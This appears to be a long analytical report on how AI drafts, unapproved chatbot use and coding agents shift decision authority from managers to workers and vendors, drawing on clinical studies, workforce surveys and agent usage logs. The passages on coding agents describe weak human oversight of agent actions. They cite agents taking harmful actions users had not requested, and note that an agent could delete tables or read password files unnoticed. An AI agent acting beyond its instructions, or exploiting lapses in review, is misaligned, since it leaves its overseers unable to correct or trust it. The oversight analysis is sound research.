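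In the paper's examples, physicians kept the draft's courtesies but changed its medical advice. One patient's knee had recovered, but the elbow still hurt. The draft said that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening line about being glad the knee was better, but wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and that she would prefer to examine the elbow first. In another case, the draft included an offer to prescribe a different dose of a drug. The physician kept the good wishes for the patient's trip to Thailand but replaced the offer with a question about what the patient thought of the high dose and its side effects.

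In these cases, drafts influenced tone and length more than treatment, but Tai-Seale and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, so they may not be typical. Other evidence suggests that drafts also affect the substance of replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) with 100 invented messages from cancer patients. The experiment compared physicians' own replies, GPT-4's drafts, and replies that physicians wrote with GPT-4's help. The AI-assisted replies were longer and more consistent than the physicians' own. GPT-4's drafts offered more education and fewer direct instructions to act, and about 7% of them would have posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited.

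We would expect physicians who start from the same text to write more consistent replies. Patients might benefit if the shared text is good, but they might also lose the differences in judgement that lead one physician to notice something another misses. The experiment used simulated records, so it shows that drafts can make replies more consistent, but not how large the effect is in a real clinic.

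Physicians still add information that the software lacks. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by revising drafts. They most often edited drafts to adapt generic answers to local practice and to what their patients expected. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports that a study by Poursoltan and colleagues found that messages interpreting clinical information took the most time each, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because physicians made them so often.

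A draft can also settle matters that no one thought of as decisions for software. A patient in Colorado asked where she could send her doctor a holiday gift basket. The draft politely declined, stating that a health care provider "cannot accept personal gifts". English and colleagues point out that the American Medical Association's ethics code permits gifts in limited circumstances. A busy clinician might well send such a courteous reply, which would in effect set a gift policy that nobody at the clinic had chosen.

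The people who write the prompts have some influence over all these replies. In Groningen, the hospital used the same prompts for every specialty, and clinicians had no access to them. Epic had chosen the four message categories and, in Wisconsin, fixed the model's settings. A dermatologist there could rewrite individual drafts, but only the prompt team could change how later drafts were written.

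### What clinicians would have written without a draft

Knowing how clinicians would have replied on their own would make it easier to measure a draft's influence. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, although they did not study clinicians working with drafts. They collected 146,000 exchanges from a hospital's patient portal between 2020 and 2024, had language models draft replies, and compared the drafts with replies that clinicians wrote, either at the time or later for the research.

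They estimated editing work by matching the content of the draft to that of the clinician's reply. Recall is the share of the reply that the draft already covers, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. In a test with 300 patient messages and carefully written replies by paid clinicians, three small models averaged a recall of 26% and a precision of 7%. Someone turning such a draft into the clinician's reply would have to delete almost all of it and write about three-quarters of the reply.

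The three models tested were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and larger ones would probably do better. The best training methods raised their F1 score only from 0.10 to 0.14. But this measure can be too strict, because two good replies to the same message may have little in common. When Seegmiller and colleagues compared only the general themes of the replies, such as empathy or planning further tests, the models scored close to 0.6.

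*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's account of the research, says that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves. However, the analysis compared texts and did not time anyone. The account lists the time doctors actually spend editing as a subject for future work.

A clinician who starts from a draft may decide that it is good enough and send a reply quite different from the one she would have written herself. The less drafts resemble clinicians' own replies, the more they could change what patients read. A low match between the two suggests heavy editing only if clinicians insist on saying what they would have said without a draft.

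In one case from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's reply suggested she might need to adjust her diet while taking the drug, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), busy clinicians would have to apply their own checklist to catch such omissions. Seegmiller and colleagues found that the models were particularly bad at asking patients for more information.

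### Is an unused draft an override?

At Stanford and in New York, clinicians left about 80% of the drafts available to them unused, much as the restaurant inspectors skipped about 70% of the algorithms' picks. This suggests that people don't routinely accept whatever an assistant writes when they can write their own replies from scratch. The physicians who missed planted errors in drafts, in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, might have behaved differently if they had had that choice.

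But passing over a draft is weaker evidence of disagreement than skipping a recommended restaurant, because an inspector who skips the restaurant has made a different decision from the algorithm's. A physician who wants to write "Yes, that's fine" may start a blank reply even if the draft gives the same answer, because typing three words is quicker than cutting 50. Some clinicians in Groningen who chose a blank reply may have barely read the draft, since that group took a median of 34 seconds to begin, compared with 53 seconds for those who chose the draft and kept some of it.

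A draft can also influence clinicians who decide not to use it. In San Diego, physicians spent extra time reading, which suggests that they looked at the drafts even though they could ignore them. The utilization rate therefore probably overstates how often clinicians disagree with drafts, and may understate how often drafts affect what they write.

The finding that people often override prediction tools seems to carry over to these assistants in direction, at least for GPT-4 drafts that clinicians could freely ignore. The finding that overriding adds little remains untested here, because none of the live studies compared patients' health after replies that began from drafts with their health after replies that clinicians wrote themselves. The physician's judgement seems better in the cases of the elbow and the possible pregnancy, but these are individual examples.

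Front-line staff also kept formal authority in all the live studies, as they did in most of the studies of prediction tools. The hospitals and Epic chose this arrangement. In Groningen, the software did not let clinicians send a draft immediately, so that they had to review it first.

The studies offer less evidence about protection from blame. In San Diego, messages to patients ended by default with a line saying that the named physician had "reviewed and edited" the text. A physician who sent a wrong dose above that line would find it hard to blame the software. The studies also cannot show whether management's limits matter more than the quality of the drafts, because no hospital varied how free its staff were to write their own replies.

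### If the system sent the reply itself

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth analysis, does not foresee a time when a portal will answer patients without a clinician editing the reply first. Epic, meanwhile, is considering agents that would help health systems reduce delays for appointments, according to *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026). *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) describes a new feature that lets Epic's agents carry out tasks in other companies' software.

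If a hospital let an agent send routine replies, the utilization rate for those messages would be 100%, which would be as uninformative as an override rate of zero. The hospital would also have to decide which messages deserve an answer. Staff in New York now make that decision by leaving four patients in five without a reply. An agent that answered everything would send a message to those patients too.

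## Surveys of workers' unapproved use of generative AI

The clinicians in the live studies worked with drafts that their hospitals had chosen to offer. Many other workers use ChatGPT or a similar assistant in a browser for their jobs without their employer's authorization. This is unapproved use, which journalists often call "shadow AI".

A worker who brings her own AI chooses the tool, decides which tasks to give it and decides whether to tell anyone. Management usually made the first two choices for prediction tools, because it bought and installed them. For example, the firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied picked the hiring test and had it rate applicants. A recruiter could hardly have built such a test herself, since it takes records of how long many past employees stayed. Now she can paste two résumés into a free chatbot and ask whom to interview. She can also decide whether to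 tell the firm, which recorded the test's rating automatically but won't have a record of the chatbot's answer.

### What employees told researchers in Melbourne

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in 47 countries about AI. More than 48,000 people, including more than 32,000 workers, answered between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped pay for the research, but the university team conducted it independently.

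Of the employees, 58% said they intentionally used AI at work at least every few months. Those who used AI could name more than one source. Free public tools were the most common answer (70%), followed by tools from the employer (42%) and public tools that the employee paid for (18%). At least 12% must therefore have used both free public tools and their employer's. A free tool isn't necessarily unapproved, because some employers let staff use ChatGPT.

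Other questions asked employees how often they did certain things, from "never" to "very often". Among those who used AI, 44% had at some point used it in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines (including 13% who had done so only "rarely"), 56% had used it without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Only about two in five employees said their organization had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know whether it did. About 6% reported a ban.

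Among employees who use AI, behaviour such as uploading company information to public tools was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%) and least common where it had no policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but these figures leave out everyone who obeyed a ban by not using AI. Of the 27% of employees who never used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that their employer did not approve or allow it. That is about 4% of all employees, which is not trivial when only 6% report a ban. Companies may also introduce bans because staff have already uploaded something sensitive. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, reports that Samsung introduced a ban in 2023 after employees put source code into a public chatbot.

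### What employees told researchers in Germany

The best academic survey addressed a narrower question. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) used interviews with about 9,800 employees in Germany from the second half of 2024, with funding from the federal labour ministry. They asked respondents to name their most important AI application at work and then to say whether their employer had formally introduced it.

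About 64% of employees used AI at least occasionally, but only about a third of these users said that their employer had introduced their main tool. Roughly 43% of all employees therefore relied mainly on AI that their employer had not introduced. Employers played a larger role in introducing specialized software. About half of the people whose main tool came from their employer used AI that produces diagnoses or analyses, compared with about 30% of other users. We would expect this pattern if prediction tools still mostly reach workers through management while general-purpose assistants often don't.

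The researchers drew the sample from administrative records instead of a commercial panel, and weighted it to match the workforce by skill, age and firm size. But only one in ten of the people they selected completed an interview. If people interested in AI were more willing to take part, the 64% is too high, and the weights would not fully correct for that.

Arntz and colleagues call AI use "informal" when the employer did not introduce the tool. This includes both an engineer whose boss casually recommended ChatGPT and one whose boss would be angry if they found out.

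### Why the estimates differ

Surveys that seem to measure the same thing often count different behaviour in different groups of people. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 25,000 UK workers in May and June 2026 and found that two-thirds had used generative AI for work. Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers* (2026) reports that almost one third used it without their employers knowing, which could be read as a third of all workers. TechRadar's *I've just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour* gives the figure as nearly a third of those who used generative AI, or about a fifth of all workers. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports from the same survey that almost one in ten workers had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of.

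Companies that sell AI also publish such surveys. Salesforce's *AI is widespread in Australian workplaces but fragmentation is holding back impact* counts tools that the employer did not provide or did not approve, so it may include approved tools that workers found for themselves.

| Survey | What workers reported | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Ever broke a policy or guideline on AI | 44% | Employees who use AI |
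| Gillespie and colleagues | Ever used AI without knowing whether it was allowed | 56% | Employees who use AI |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Ever avoided revealing their use of AI | 61% | Employees who use AI |
| Arntz and colleagues | Employer did not introduce their main AI tool | About two-thirds | Employees who use AI |
| Deloitte, in TechRadar | Use generative AI without the employer's knowledge | Nearly a third | Users of generative AI |
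| Deloitte, in Claims Journal | Used a tool the employer banned or would disapprove of | Almost 10% | All workers |
| Salesforce | Use tools the employer did not provide or approve | 56% | Australian workers who use AI |

Only the first and sixth rows come close to measuring rule-breaking, and the sixth depends partly on workers' guesses about what their employers would think.

Employers' own estimates are lower still. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, surveyed 604 companies with at least 20 employees. Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025) reports that 8% of these companies described staff use of private AI tools as widespread and 17% knew of isolated cases. Another 17% weren't sure but assumed that it happened. A share of companies is not comparable with a share of employees, but the managers who answered probably didn't know about most of the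 use that the German employees described.

Workers may also hide their use from researchers. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study, cites research in which people reported up to 40% less generative AI use for themselves than for others. Gillespie and colleagues similarly found that 47% of AI users admitted to inappropriate use, while 63% said they had seen or heard of it in others. The gap doesn't directly measure dishonesty, because several people can hear about the same colleague's misuse.

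A list experiment is one way to get more honest answers, because it hides each person's response to the sensitive question. In its simplest form, one group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. A second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used an AI tool that my employer bans." If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.2, about 40% of people have probably used a banned tool. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used a version of this method to ask participants in online studies whether AI had ever helped them complete one. They point out that their wording covered any help from AI, whether or not the study's instructions forbade it. Their results therefore don't separate forbidden use from permitted use.

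*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) dealt with the wording more directly in its survey of freelancers. The survey asked what a client's AI policy allowed, on a scale from no use to automating the work, and then asked on the same scale what the freelancer would do "in reality". Employers could learn more from the gap between the two answers than from most of the percentages in the table.

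### Evidence that workers gain authority

The best reason to think that authority has moved to workers is that they conceal their AI use. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) finds that workers often hide it from managers and evaluators but discuss it openly with colleagues. Some consultants, for example, shared their methods with peers but hid the time savings from clients who paid a fixed price. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that one reason workers in Deloitte's survey kept their use secret was that they worried managers would think AI could do their jobs.

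In Fama and Jensen's terms, hiding AI use weakens monitoring. Suppose an analyst at the furniture maker uses a chatbot to write a market report in one day but hands it in after four days. Her manager can judge the report but can't tell how much work went into it, so the analyst decides what to do with the other three days.

Workers have also started using AI before their employers had rules about it. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, consulted employees in health, finance and law who had started using generative AI on their own initiative, often without their employers' involvement or knowledge. In Deloitte's 2026 research on workplace trends, 44% of UK workers said they had used AI to automate part of their job, "often without their employer's knowledge". These workers decided for themselves which tasks to automate, which would once have required a budget and a project team.

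These choices could affect decisions as well as methods. An assistant may help the analyst learn about a market that her manager has no time to study. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would give her more real authority over what the manager approves. About half of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey said they at least sometimes used AI instead of working with colleagues or supervisors. If the analyst stops bringing her manager half-formed questions, the manager loses a chance to learn what choices went into the report.

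### Evidence that the gain is small

Frequent AI users are more likely than occasional users to rely mainly on their employer's tools. In Germany, 45% of people whose main tool came from their employer used AI often or always, compared with 23% of other users. Employer-introduced tools were the main ones for only a third of all users, but for about half of frequent users. If frequent use influences decisions more than occasional use, counting everyone who has ever used an outside tool exaggerates how much control management has lost.

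Employers also seem to be catching up with their workers. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, a Weizenbaum Institute survey of German companies, found that the share regularly using at least one AI application rose from 50% in 2024 to 62% in 2025. In a Deloitte survey of 1,000 people in Ireland, reported by IFSC.ie, the share whose company encouraged generative AI rose from 24% to 46% in a year, although only 35% had an employer who paid for it.

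*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) suggests that workers' choices about AI are related to their employers'. It draws on the European Working Conditions Survey, which asks whether people use AI tools at work but not how often. Across 303 combinations of industry and country, the share of workers who used AI was closely correlated with the share of enterprises that did (r = 0.86). This may be because some kinds of work suit AI better than others. Still, there can be few industries where many workers use AI but few enterprises do.

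Employer-provided tools can also make workers easier to monitor. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025) describes Argo, an assistant at a national laboratory that logged each user's name and the time of use. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 42% of employees in organizations that used AI said it had increased monitoring and surveillance at work, while 13% said it had reduced them. Arntz and colleagues found that German employees with an employer-introduced tool were 3 to 7 percentage points more likely to say that AI assigned their tasks, set their hours or evaluated their performance, though all three were rare. This difference disappeared among people at the same workplace, so workers who bring their own chatbots may still be supervised by AI.

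*UK senior leaders more likely to use Shadow AI tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey by the technology company TrustedTech in which 62% of UK senior leaders used unapproved AI tools, compared with 31% of employees below decision-maker level. One company's survey is weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, much unapproved use doesn't transfer authority to the front line, because senior users such as finance directors already have plenty of it.

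Senior staff can also tolerate rule-breaking by others. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some participants whose employers banned generative AI used it anyway. One participant, to whom colleagues sometimes reported, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use and expected to keep doing so if people used it responsibly and their work seemed better. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, because the colleagues could use AI only as long as their superior let them.

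The most important objection is that choosing how to do a task differs from having the right to decide its outcome. The analyst could always choose what to put in her report, and her manager still decides whether to enter the market. If she copies the chatbot's conclusion without much thought, she gains control over her method but loses some real authority over the content to the software and its vendor. Two-thirds of AI users in Gillespie and colleagues' survey had at some point relied on AI output without evaluating it. A survey can count this as initiative even though the worker decided less than before.

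Workers who hide their use of AI may also lose the protection from blame that recommendations seemed to give judges in Kentucky. An employee who presents a chatbot's analysis as her own can't blame the chatbot without admitting that she used it. So the third pattern from the field studies probably doesn't hold for hidden AI use, and could even reverse.

### Spreadsheets as a precedent

Arntz and colleagues contrast AI with earlier waves of technology, which usually required large investments and spread from the top of a company. That description fits risk scores well, but not spreadsheets, which employees could build without asking anyone once their office had computers. IT departments use the term "shadow IT" for technology that staff adopt without approval, and *Detecting Shadow AI* describes generative AI as its fastest wave so far. In a small 2023 survey of one IT department, *LLM-based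 Interaction for Content Generation* (2023) found that 9 of 19 respondents already took notes, wrote documentation or managed their time with software that their organization had not provided.

Suppose a production planner at the furniture maker uses a private spreadsheet to calculate how many hinges to order each month. The purchasing manager sees the order but not the formula, and she signs because the last 20 orders were fine. The planner has real authority over hinge orders, and the company may discover this only when he is away. An employee with a private chatbot can be in a similar position. Both workers choose the tool and the task, and management finds out late and must then decide whether to forbid the practice, tolerate it or make it official. Studies of risk scores offer little guidance on that decision because management had already made it before the research began.

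The comparison works less well for how each tool produces its answer. The planner wrote his formula and can explain it, and a colleague can open the file and check it. A chatbot's answer depends partly on training choices that neither the employee nor the company made, and if she used a personal account, the company may have no copy of the conversation.

The planner's authority may also last longer than the analyst's. His manager would need weeks to rebuild the spreadsheet, but she could put the analyst's question to a chatbot right away. An employee whose influence comes from hidden AI use may lose much of it once her manager uses the same tools. Employees seem to use unapproved AI more out of habit than for any special advantage. In a UK survey by Microsoft, which sells AI tools to employers, 41% said they did so because they were used to it in their personal lives, and 28% said their company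 offered no approved option.

The comparison fits agents even less well. The planner gets a suggested number from his spreadsheet, but he still has to place the order himself. If he gives an unapproved agent access to his work account, it could email the supplier and place the order for him, and the supplier would see only his name.

### What self-reports leave out

None of these surveys follows a decision from proposal to outcome. They count how many people use AI and how often, which is a poor guide to how much it matters. An employee who once asked a chatbot which of two suppliers to drop counts as a less frequent user than one who has it correct her commas every morning. The surveys also can't show what the employee choosing between suppliers would have recommended without AI, or whether her manager would have agreed, and she may not know herself.

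Override rates don't exist for unapproved use either. If a recruiter's own chatbot recommends one candidate and she hires another, nobody records that she departed from its advice. So we can't tell whether people overrule assistants they chose themselves more or less often than tools their employers gave them. They might trust an assistant more because they picked it, or they might ask it only when they already doubt their own judgement.

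Company records would fill only part of the gap. The national laboratory's logs included the chosen model and the length of each question and answer, but the system did not automatically store the text, so the logs did not show what scientists asked about. To measure an effect on decisions, researchers would need to give an assistant to some randomly chosen teams before others and compare the teams' decisions.

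The surveys in Melbourne and Germany date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025. They asked workers how often they used AI, but not what it could do without them. An employee whose private agent answered suppliers' emails all day would have given the same answer as a colleague who used AI just as often to correct commas.

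## Usage records of coding agents: who plans, acts and approves

An agent's logs can show which actions it took and when it requested an employee's permission, even if she doesn't remember how much she left to it. The largest published set of such records covers Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In February, June and August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how often people let the agent act without asking, how often they stop it, and which decisions they make themselves.

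A session is one conversation with the agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it.

### What the logs measure

Anthropic's February 2026 report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, compares users by how many sessions they have had. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

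These differences don't necessarily mean that people changed with experience. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the report averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to supervise less from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so part of the difference may come from users adjusting that setting to their taste.

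Anthropic's June report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a language model to analyze about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

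The June report's percentages give the share of decisions that people made, but they don't weight those decisions by importance. Suppose a programmer at the furniture maker asks Claude Code to show clerks the delivery date beside each invoice. She makes two of the three planning decisions, and Claude makes eight of the ten execution decisions. One of Claude's decisions is to read the date from a field that turns out to hold the date the supplier promised, not the date the goods arrived. As a result, a clerk could approve payment for hinges that haven't arrived. In the percentages, that decision counts the same as the choice of which file to put the new code in.

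The June report also counted Claude's actions after each instruction, which averaged about ten. The average rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and fell to about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Users whom the model rated as experts in the task also set off more actions per instruction than novices, 12 compared with five. A long unattended run could therefore mean that the user gave precise instructions or that she left the planning to Claude.

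In Anthropic's August counts of what users clicked, users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate for permission requests at 93% in March, so rejections fell from 7% to 3% of requests in about five months. That could mean that Claude proposed fewer bad commands, or that people read the requests less carefully. The counts also cover only the requests that people saw, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

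### The four steps in a coding session

Fama and Jensen's four steps apply both to the whole task and to each command the agent runs along the way:

| Step | The whole task | One command |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | User, sometimes choosing from Claude's options | Claude |
| Ratification | User, if Claude presents a plan | User, or an automated check |
| Implementation | Claude | Claude |
| Monitoring | User, by interrupting the work or reviewing the code | User, if she watches or reads the log |

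For a single command, Claude both proposes the action and carries it out. This is normal in organizations as long as someone else approves and monitors the action.

The figure of 70% probably overstates how much people determine the plan over the whole task. When Claude stopped work on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops in the February report). A user who picks one of them has approved a proposal but may not have thought of any of the options.

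A randomized trial suggests that coding agents can strongly influence how their users choose between defensible options. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The effect on their final policy recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant.

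A classifier applied to those sessions might attribute many of the choices to the participants. Still, programmers may resist an agent's suggestions more when they know their own software well and have to work with the result. Programmers rejected 39% of plans, which indicates that they often resist.

### Have people stopped supervising?

Anthropic's February report suggests that a 97% approval rate and more auto-approval among experienced users may reflect a change in how people supervise, though they could also mean that people have largely stopped supervising. New users approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The report concludes that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. It also warns that legally requiring people to approve every action would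 create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

The interruption rate gives this explanation limited support. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had enough help. If the same shares apply to experienced users, who interrupted Claude in 9% of turns, they did so to correct or inform it in about 3% of turns. The 9% also includes sessions without auto-approval, so it doesn't show how closely people watched once they had stopped approving actions.

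Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The February report presents this as a sign that people were granting more autonomy and getting better results. That may be right, but if more interruptions are evidence of active monitoring and fewer interventions are evidence of well-placed trust, it is unclear what result would show that supervision had declined.

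Plan rejections are better evidence that people still supervise. Users reject plans 13 times as often as permission requests, so they are not approving everything out of habit. A programmer can check a plan against what she wants in one reading, but a command may be one of dozens, and she may need to know what the agent did earlier to judge it. Users may also disagree with more of the plans. The comparison is somewhat skewed against permission requests, however, because many users chose a mode that produces plans, and they may reject a plan only to ask for changes.

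An independent survey points to a similar division. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, questioned 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

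Yet 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as reading sensitive files or using the internet, without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review actions less closely, and they did not compensate by using more safeguards.

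These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers in general, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions, many because people finished suspiciously fast. But the results fit the logs well. Anthropic's explanation seems right about plans and finished code, while the more pessimistic one seems right about individual actions. This difference matters because some actions leave no trace in the code. If an agent deletes a customer table or reads a file of passwords while adding the delivery date, a colleague could check every line of the new program and find nothing wrong. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited the agent's actions.

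People may also have too little time to supervise everything. In the June report, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, and a typical session had about four turns. At 240 words a minute, reading a session would take about 40 minutes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which is a new kind of work.

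One participant in the interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely defeats its purpose, because the user becomes "more of a maintainer of AI". Companies may also feel pressure to supervise agents less closely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), an engineer outside Anthropic, points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, leaving an agent waiting for an hour may do less harm than answering it without checking.

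### A new default approver

Until August 2026, people approved Claude Code's actions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automated approval as an optional preview, with Claude making permission decisions "on your behalf". On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans. On 22 October the company announced that most Claude apps would get the same default the next week. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists automated approval as the starting mode for terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code on every plan.

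*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Some of this increase is automatic, because an agent that asks fewer questions stops less often. But longer runs also affect when a person can intervene. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for him to review. He could still reject the changes in the morning, but if he was asleep, he couldn't have stopped any action during the run.

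In the field studies, the organization responsible for a decision usually set the limits on how far people could depart from a tool, as Allegheny County did. With coding agents, the vendor's default now sets some of the limits. Administrators can still choose the starting mode for everyone in their organization, turn off automated approval, or require the agent to ask before using certain tools. If they do nothing, Anthropic's choice of approver applies. The organization keeps formal authority over the arrangement, but the vendor has real authority, much as the deputy did over the school timetable.

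This shift varies by customer. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made automated approval the default for all 550 of its employees, so its own management set the rule. Anthropic promised to email administrators at large enterprise customers before changing their default. A small firm where no administrator follows such announcements is more likely to have been switched to automated approval without anyone there deciding to adopt it.

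A default is weaker than a rule because users with permission can change it. Many users had already changed the old default. They may be less likely to change the new one, because it suits people who want fewer interruptions, and those people had the most reason to change the old one. The number of users who switch back to approving actions themselves would be a good measure of how much authority the new default has shifted.

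### Other developers and other kinds of work

Anthropic sells the product it is studying and used its own models to classify the sessions. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the underlying data. In the June report, automatic logs confirmed the classifier's label for more than 90% of the sessions it marked as changing code. This is good evidence that the classifier can distinguish coding from other work, but not that it can identify who made a decision. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on "the majority of sessions", which could mean little more than half. The direction of the split between planning and execution is probably reliable because the gap is so large, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

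The move to automated approval does not appear to be limited to Anthropic. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar system at Cursor, which makes another coding tool. An automated reviewer is now the default for new users and blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. In this mode, users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. These figures again come from a company describing its own product.

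Surveys seem to show more caution. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) cites a May 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figures because the survey counts each person once, while someone who starts five sessions a day has far more weight in the logs than someone who starts one a week. The survey also came before the default changed. Meyers also describes a survey of people who build AI systems, in which 65% of teams using agents let them write data only with a person in the loop and 25% gave them full autonomy.

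Independent confirmation matters most for the safety of automated approval. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that automated approval is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions (*Simon Willison's Weblog*, 2026). But he wants more outside evidence that it can withstand malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

Records from other occupations are scarce. The February report also examined 998,481 tool calls, or single actions such as a database query, by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Because roughly half of the calls still came from outside software, The Decoder's headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is exaggerated. The sample also overstates software's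 share of agents, because one programming task can involve many file edits, each counted as a call.

A person appeared to be involved in 73% of these calls. Anthropic treats such estimates as upper bounds because its classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none, such as when an agent was only checking a message that a person had written. Involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

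The June report includes lawyers, managers and salespeople who used Claude Code, but it classified most sessions as software work. A programmer can run a test to see whether new code works, but a lawyer checking an agent's contract summary may have to read the contract, which takes much of the time she hoped to save. The February report acknowledges that people in such fields may be slower to stop approving individual actions, or may supervise differently.

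### What carries over when the system acts

Programmers still hold formal authority over the task. They choose it, can reject the plan and, in most of the examples, decide whether to use the code. By default, they no longer approve individual commands, although they can usually regain that right by changing a setting. The finding that front-line staff keep formal authority therefore applies to the task but not to the actions within it.

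The finding that people often override prediction tools also applies to coding agents only at the planning stage. Users reject plans about as often as hiring managers, inspectors and other staff departed from some prediction tools, but they rarely reject commands, even when the agent asks for approval.

It is harder to say whether users' rejections improve the results. In August, Anthropic compared sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those with automated approval. This fits the finding that people's checks add little. But the difference may also reflect the type of work, because users chose how to approve actions and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where the same mistake does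 more damage.

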